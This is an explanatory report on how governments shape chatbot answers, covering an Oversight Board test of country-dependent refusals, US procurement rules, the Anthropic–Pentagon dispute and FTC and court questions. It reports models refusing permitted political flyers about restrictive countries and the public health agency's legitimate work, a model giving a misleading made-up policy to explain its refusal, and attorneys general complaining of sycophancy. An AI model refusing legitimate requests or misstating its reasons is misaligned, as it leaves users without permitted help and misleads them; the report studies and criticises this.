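The case for the European duties is that a tool used by this many voters should not steer them by accident. Critics object that "negative effects" on public debate is a vague standard, and a company that faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may decide it is safest not to answer political questions. But the Act also counts damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Whether these safeguards are enough to prevent excessive caution will depend on how the Commission reacts when a chatbot refuses too often.

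### How a local rule can travel

Each of these rules formally applies only within one jurisdiction, but its effect can reach further, depending on how the developer implements it. Turkey's order blocked posts in Turkey and did not change Grok's answers elsewhere. A developer can also limit a filter or a system prompt to users in one country, much as social media companies hide a post only where it is illegal. But training affects users everywhere, because all users of a model share the same parameters. A model trained to avoid criticising the king of Thailand will also avoid it for a user in Brisbane.

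In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to find out whether something like this already happens. It compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that lack such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

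The Board made seven kinds of request in English. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were the yes-or-no questions described above, about a government's performance, protest and support. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against an authority and for a limerick that depicted or endorsed such violence. Each request named one of four targets in each place: an office, a person, an institution or the government as a whole. The Board made each request five times, for a total of 14,000, and received 13,524 usable answers. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

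The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the odds were clearly higher for that group, but with only five places on each side, the size of the difference is uncertain. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models, as the rates for eight of the ten show.

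| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against Erdoğan, its explanation was that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", even though it had written the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused, and that they can mislead users because they sound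 like a real policy.

The other requests showed no comparable gap in refusals. The models declined 41% of opinion questions about both groups, and more than 90% of requests involving violence. But when they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. A few models that often gave opinions account for most of these differences: Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast for support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models for protest.

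### Why the models refused

The Board could not determine the cause because it saw only the models' answers. But it sent its requests from an Australian internet address, and *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that the results therefore don't just reflect a company applying Chinese law to requests that seem to come from China.

Training data is a more plausible cause, since Chinese state media have already left traces in American models, but propaganda doesn't explain the refusals well. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting any of the restrictive authorities, and nearly always gave human rights as a reason, but it still refused to write flyers against several of their leaders. It may instead have learned from news reports that criticising these leaders is dangerous.

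That is consistent with the idea that models are trying to protect users. Of 232 answers that advised against protest in the restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about the permissive ones. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. The Board treats its test user as an Australian, but the request for a flyer began by mentioning a protest in, for example, Thailand, and did not mention Australia. A model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Thailand. This makes the caution more understandable, but a refusal is still poor protection. A person planning to protest in Bangkok probably knows the danger better than the model, and a flyer with a warning attached could help them more.

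Developers may also have made their models cautious about breaking the law. All six companies tell their users to obey local laws, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia nearly always mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. But the refusals match the laws only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every anti-Erdoğan flyer the Board requested, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan has no such law in force, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above at least one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. General caution about sensitive subjects would explain these refusals better than caution about breaking the law.

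Post-training probably matters a lot, whichever of these associations it strengthens. Google's two models presumably learned from similar text, but one refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. The Board suspects that training data creates weak associations and that later alignment training produces the more consistent behaviour.

Neglect could explain why the gap remained at release. Anthropic could have produced it without anyone wanting Claude to protect Xi Jinping, by training the model to be careful with political material and not comparing the results country by country. The Board's test of flyers and limericks took about 400 requests per model, which any of these companies could run in an afternoon. GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups, so even a cautious model can be consistent.

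A follow-up study could separate some of these causes. If researchers told the model that the user lived in Brisbane and the refusals disappeared, concern for the user's safety would be the likely reason for the original refusals. If the model also refused to mock an invented king whose invented country punishes insults, the law itself would matter more than anything the model had read about a real ruler.

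Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to questions from *Fortune* (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). The Associated Press got no immediate replies either (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). The results apply to the versions that the Board tested in March 2026, and its small set of prompts can't show how often users meet such refusals. The Board tested the underlying models, so a chatbot app with its own instructions and filters may behave differently.

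### What the Board wants companies to do

The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but for AI developers its recommendations are only advice. It asks them to:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's output, at any stage from training to release, and explain how they responded
- publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with international human rights law
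- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced or blocked an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally, report them and correct them
- document all this for the businesses and governments that build products on the model.

Disclosure of government requests should be the easiest measure to adopt. Google, Meta and X already publish information about government demands to remove posts or search results, and similar reports for AI models would have shown what, if anything, Google changed after the Indian minister's complaint. These reports would not cover pressure that doesn't come as a request. A developer that trains its model to pass China's test is following a published standard and may never receive a request about a particular answer.

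The notice to users is harder to provide. A company can display the reason when a filter blocks an answer because of a Turkish court order, but when a model refuses because of something it learned in training, nobody has recorded a reason, and the model's own explanation may be made up. A notice that cited Thai law in such a case could be as misleading as Claude's supposed rule about all political figures. For learned restrictions, companies would do better to publish each new model's refusal rates by country, which outsiders could check by repeating the test.

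## Government purchasing rules and the Anthropic dispute

A government can influence chatbots as a customer even if it has no law on what they may say. It writes the behaviour it wants into a contract, and a developer that wants the money has to provide it. The developer can refuse a contract, unlike a law, but refusing gets harder the more the government spends, and harder still if the government can retaliate beyond taking its business elsewhere. In 2026 the US government used both its spending and its power to retaliate as leverage.

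### How one customer's demand can reach everyone

If a developer meets an agency's demand by retraining its main model, the change affects every user, as it would with a local law. The developer can avoid this by using a system prompt or a separately trained version for that agency alone. Anthropic, for example, supplies national security agencies with dedicated models called Claude Gov.

Whether a developer makes a separate version for an agency often depends on cost. Suppose the agency would pay $20 million a year. If a separate version costs $5 million a year to train, test and maintain, the developer will probably make one. If it costs $30 million, the developer must turn the agency down or change the model everyone uses, and it may prefer the change if it expects few other customers to object. The expense recurs because developers can't update a language model like ordinary software.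 According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each replacement before it goes into use.

Agencies sometimes use the ordinary commercial product, so their complaints are more likely to affect the public. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A developer can solve such a problem by exempting one customer or by making the model less cautious for everyone, and only the second would change the answers other people get.

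### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

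The order names only one such dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. That is a factual error, and few people would defend it in a tool for government work.

The order doesn't apply to models that developers sell to the public, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate those. A company can still sell the public a chatbot with any political leaning, as long as the one it offers agencies complies.

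In a memo of 11 December 2025, the White House budget office required agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practical, into existing ones. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases, agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of bias tests. The memo relies mainly on disclosure, but vendors disclose this information to the agency, so the public may never see it.

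### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, turned the principles into a standard clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the current text on 28 September.

| Version | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology | Government's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make commercial efforts to comply | Names diversity programmes as ideological dogma | Use of the model for "any lawful Government purpose" |
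| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" compliance | Bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Drops the March licence; allows suspension until the contractor fixes performance problems |
| Issued 28 September, effective 19 October | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Drops most of the earlier wording, but keeps testing for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time |

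The word "ensure" in the June draft set a standard that no developer could be certain of meeting. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one slanted answer could have put a contractor in breach even if it had done everything possible to prevent it. Under "reasonable efforts", compliance depends on how the contractor designed, trained and configured the model.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency revised the policy after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, including criticism from industry. The revised policy closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle but drops most of the language of the neutrality principle. GSA also capped what a contractor can owe at 25% of the affected order's value if the government ends a contract for cause and has to remove the model.

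The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. A construction company with a federal contract can normally use whatever chatbot it likes for its own office work, so the government's preferences are less likely to spread through its contractors to the rest of the market. Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting contractor policies or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

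GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that doesn't first require a formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's 13 October alert, the agency planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November and follow with a formal rulemaking. The public will be able to comment again then, but FedScoop found no dates for the rulemaking.

### What a buyer may ask for

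A good argument for the rules is that a buyer may specify what it buys. Agencies can use language models to summarise evidence, draft letters and answer the public, and a politically slanted model could bias that work without any official having chosen the slant. Voters can't remove a developer as they can a government. A developer that dislikes the rules can also give up its federal business and still sell to everyone else.

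Deciding what counts as ideological is difficult. Suppose an official asks a model whether diverse teams perform better, and the model answers that the evidence is mixed and describes some studies that found a benefit. Reviewers might disagree about whether this is an accurate answer or unsolicited ideological content. The clause doesn't settle the matter, because it also lets the government test for "other factors determined by the Government".

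The government might keep its test questions secret, since developers can train a model to pass questions they know, as they can with China's test. But a developer that can't see the questions can't dispute the result. Developers would be safer avoiding anything that might displease the officials in charge, especially because those officials can suspend the model at any time. A later administration could use the same wording against right-wing opinions, for example by treating scepticism about climate policy as ideological content.

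The order bans intentional bias, so a developer that leaves alone whatever leaning its model picked up in pretraining has arguably complied, while one that tries to correct that leaning has made a deliberate political judgement. The change from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it doesn't define a neutral answer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

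In February 2026, the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, which made fear of displeasing officials easier to understand. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in her order, mostly from undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a human decision.

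In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

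The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first treated the company as a danger and the second implied that it was essential to national security.

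Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA removed Claude from its government-wide AI platform the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others moved to end their use of it.

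The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified it in a four-page memo that called the company "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The ban on contractors put much more pressure on Anthropic than losing the Pentagon's own business would have. Evidence that the government did not rebut suggested the full measures could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

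The "woke" label had little to do with the terms in dispute. The July 2025 order covers neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons, and Hegseth complained about Anthropic's terms of service and "Silicon Valley ideology", not slanted answers. Michael's memo warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but the judge found very little in the record to explain the memo's concerns. At a court hearing in May, the Pentagon again objected to Anthropic's "ideological" views, meaning the company's views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same time, the administration was trying to work out how to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model.

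### Two courts and two outcomes

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures later that month. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the designation and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

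On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the law on supply chain risks. The officials' words and actions showed "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", not a real fear of sabotage. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no authority to issue his directive, and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the judgment cancelled one designation and made the March injunction permanent. The judgment left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

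The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, ruled against Anthropic. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

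The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But under the law it was applying, the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract.

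The two rulings can both remain in force because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated business. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after Hegseth's announcement, was right about the California case but has so far been wrong about the other case.

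Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

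### Limits on use and values in the model

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow certain values, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The two limits in dispute were part of the usage policy for the Pentagon. Judge Lin called them "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already in use there.

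If Anthropic had given in, it would have deleted two restrictions from an agreement, but Claude's answers would have stayed the same. A customer can also have permission to use a model for a task that it has been trained to refuse. This seems to have happened at the public health agency, whose staff had a legitimate use for the model but still met refusals.

The appeals court made training an issue in the dispute when its majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. They also cited past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved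 them.

The judges were right that training affects what a model refuses, and testing may not reveal every refusal in advance. But every developer trains its models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If the ability to train refusals into an update is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI supplier. It could then choose suppliers based on how much it trusts their views, which would give suppliers a reason to keep their disagreements private or train their models to be more compliant.

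One argument for the designation is that the military can't depend on a supplier that might withhold a critical tool. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, he writes, but reserving control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its own terms or buy another model, but it doesn't justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

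### Whether the pressure changed a model

Some developers responded to the pressure, but only in documented dealings over contracts. Axios reports that other model makers accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard, and Anthropic had offered to drop most of its restrictions before the talks failed. The California court's chronology does not mention Anthropic retraining any model because of the government's measures, nor do the Associated Press and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer accounts of the appeal. FedScoop and Wiley do not name any model that a developer changed to satisfy GSA's clause.

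A change could still have happened without appearing in any of these accounts. Developers rarely explain why they adjust their training, and a company that expects a government test may prepare its next model before any official asks. Researchers could compare models released before and after the July 2025 order, but other changes between versions would make it hard to tell whether the order caused any difference.

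GSA's clause may eventually produce better evidence, because it requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. But these notices go to the government, not the public, and a developer that had made its model more agreeable to officials might not consider the change bias.

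## Consumer law, official threats and constitutional limits in the United States

A developer can avoid the government's purchasing rules by giving up federal contracts, but consumer law applies to everything it sells to the public. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that acts against false advertising, proposed to treat some hidden steering of a model's answers as deceiving its users. The government may punish a company for lying about its product, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, generally stops it from punishing a company for its opinions. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot's answers.

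### The Commission's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a test that the FTC (1983) set out in a letter to Congress, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. In the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Commission applies this test to AI as follows:

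1. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect a model to aim for accuracy, unless they ask for something else, such as entertainment.
3. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another objective contradicts this expectation. The Commission's example is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.
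4. The contradiction is material because users rely on the answers. The Commission cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
5. The steering is therefore likely to be deceptive, whatever the company's reason for it.

The theory covers deliberate steering, not hallucinations, which are false statements that models make by mistake. A company can also avoid liability by telling users that its model puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a line buried in the terms of service or a single notice that later marketing obscures may not be enough. The Commission wants the notice to be more prominent the further the model departs from what users expect, but it offers little guidance on what would be sufficient.

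The theory is most convincing when a company makes a specific promise. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as free of political instructions but uses the system prompt to instruct it to favour one party's candidates. Users can't see the prompt, and some would choose another product if they could. An investigator could compare the advertisement with the prompt without deciding which party deserves favour.

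Existing law probably covers that case. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the FTC, credits the draft with restating that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The agency has already acted against companies that overstated what an AI lawyer or a detector of AI-written text could do. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the think tank FDD argues more broadly that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical questions.

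The theory is much harder to apply to a company that only claims to aim for accuracy. The FTC would have to decide which answers are accurate and which training choices distorted them. In 2004 it refused to make a similar judgment about Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman at the time, Timothy Muris, saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, add that the *Encyclopedia Americana* once promised to be free of political bias. The FTC has brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over how they sold their books, but never over whether the articles were objective.

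The second step, about what users expect, lacks evidence. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, point out that the Commission cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data. The 90% figure suggests users trust the answers, but not that they think the developer has no point of view. The companies also make different promises. The Commission quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's claim that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

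The three groups also object that there is no unaltered model for a developer to depart from. A developer that trains its model to offset a lean from pretraining has steered the model, and may have made it more accurate. The Commission concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw", but says that a model forced to put one ideological objective above everything else crosses it.

### A draft without legal force

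Even a final policy statement would only announce how the Commission understands the law and plans to enforce it. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to prove that it violated Section 5 itself. BCLP (2026), another law firm, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comments on this one. The FTC Act has a separate procedure for making binding rules on deceptive practices.

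Another agency failed in court when it tried to enforce a similar statement. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, adopted a policy statement on internet freedom, and in 2008 it issued an order to enforce the statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements do not give an agency regulatory authority.

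The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version of its statement. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as proposed at the end of August, with no effective date. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) does not mention a final version in its summary of the agency's news from 26 October to 6 November. But a draft can influence developers, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, and adjusting the next model may cost less.

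### Colorado's law and the claim to override it

The Commission also uses its theory against state laws. Its main target is Colorado, which has replaced its original Artificial Intelligence Act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care.

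Supporters see the law as protection against discrimination that victims can't easily detect. A rejected job applicant rarely knows how software scored the application. The law requires developers to document their systems and businesses that use them to notify the people affected. When someone brings a claim under existing discrimination law, the new law divides fault between the developer and the business using the system. The developer can be held liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract.

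The Commission reads Colorado's original act as a command to alter outputs. It expects developers to protect themselves from liability by putting "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, and to hide the change from customers. In its press release, the FTC (2026) says the act appeared to coerce companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives". Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the original duty, which the Commission calls broad, would have applied only to systems that were a substantial factor in such decisions.

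The two sides also mean different things by accuracy. Software that learns from ten years of a company's hiring decisions, made by managers who preferred men, may rank women lower. That ranking accurately predicts what those managers would have done, but it may be wrong about who would do the job well. A developer that removes the penalty against women makes the software worse at predicting the managers' decisions and perhaps better at predicting job performance. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC ignores more than a decade of research when it assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

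The Commission's worry has some basis, because a developer that fears lawsuits over any difference between groups might adjust its scores even where the original prediction was sound. But Colorado does not order developers to make such adjustments or to hide them. The law also excludes systems not intended for these decisions, so it has little bearing on how a general chatbot answers a question about history or politics.

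The legal question is whether federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law because the two conflict. They conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The FTC reasons correctly that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would conflict with Section 5, but it has not identified such a law. A developer that adjusted its software to comply with Colorado's law could tell its customers, and the law firm Steptoe suggests clear disclosure as one way to comply with both laws. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC might still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of Section 5 by encouraging changes that are difficult to disclose fully. A court would have to decide whether it does, and Section 5 is a general ban on deception that does not mention AI.

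In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The order, which builds on the July 2025 purchasing order against "woke AI", cites Colorado's original act as one that might force models to give false results. Trump also requested a proposal to Congress for a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF take this request as a sign that the order's drafters knew the FTC could not override state laws by issuing a policy statement.

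### Persuasion, investigation and threat

Officials can also press a developer without making a new policy or issuing a formal legal order. In this informal coercion, often called "jawboning", they use threats or demands to push a private company to change speech.

Officials, like anyone else, may criticise a chatbot. A governor who thinks a chatbot misdescribes her tax plan can publish a rebuttal and ask the developer to correct the answer. This is persuasion as long as the developer faces no penalty for refusing. In an investigation, officials use legal powers to demand information, which is legitimate if they have reason to suspect a breach of a valid law. A threat makes punishment depend on the developer's response. It is unlawful if an official uses it to suppress speech the government could not ban directly.

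An official can use an investigation as a threat. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Bailey threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input, which could cover almost everything about how they train their models.

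Bailey called the answers factually inaccurate, but a ranking of presidents from best to worst is an opinion. He also announced that he was fighting a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". A consumer protection case needs a false claim about a product, whereas Bailey objected to a product's answers about a politician. The letters are good evidence of pressure, but they don't show that any company changed its model. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply.

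State attorneys general have also objected to chatbot answers for reasons that have little to do with politics. In a letter available from the Iowa Attorney General, a group of them complained about "delusional" answers and about sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. They cited several deaths, including teenage suicides. Preventing physical harm is a much better reason to investigate than improving a president's ranking. But the attorneys general define a delusional answer as one that is false or likely to mislead, which is broad enough to include political claims.

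Democratic officials have also been accused of coercion, in two cases that reached the Supreme Court. One concerned New York's financial regulator and the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The other concerned the Biden administration's demands that social media companies remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. Neither case was about AI, but both help determine what officials may demand from an AI developer.

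### Three Supreme Court cases from 2024

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the NRA accused Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services under a Democratic governor, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. According to its complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Vullo's alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. To judge whether an official coerced a company, courts can consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

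Bailey's letters look hard to defend by this standard, because he had the power to sue and mentioned a possible claim. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that he was not entitled to use his consumer law powers to change how chatbots rank a president. The same reasoning would apply to a Democratic attorney general who threatened xAI until Grok described a climate policy more favourably.

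*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private expression. If a model's answers have the same protection, an official cannot order a developer to remove a political lean, even if the lean is real.

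The FTC would probably reply that it is acting against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That is a good answer when the false statement is in an advertisement, but it is less convincing when the Commission infers a promise of accuracy from the nature of the product and then judges the product's political answers against that promise. The Commission also takes its examples of hidden objectives from one side of politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future Commission with different politics could do the reverse.

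In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the states of Missouri and Louisiana and several social media users argued that Biden administration officials had coerced platforms into removing posts, and Bailey was one of the lead plaintiffs. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not link particular removals to particular officials' demands or show that the same harm was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun before much of the pressure. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

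A user who suspects that an official caused a model to change its answers would face the same problem. It would probably be worse, because a retrained model may differ from its predecessor in thousands of ways, while a deleted post leaves a record. The developer receives the threat directly, so it is in a better position to sue, as Anthropic did over its military contract.

Many developers would rather avoid suing officials. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies have political reasons to appease officials. A developer's users might want to sue, but they lack the evidence, which the developer holds. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed the JAWBONE Act, which would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech. It would not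 cover state officials such as Bailey.

### Whether a model's answer is its developer's speech

Much of this protection depends on whether *Moody* extends to language models, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The case concerned companies that select other people's posts, whereas a language model writes new text, usually without anyone at the company having read or approved it.

Szóka and colleagues consider an AI model's answers to be its developer's speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reach a similar conclusion because people make choices at every stage of building a model. Courts have protected search results that reflect a company's judgement, and the Supreme Court has protected video games, whose content changes with the player's actions.

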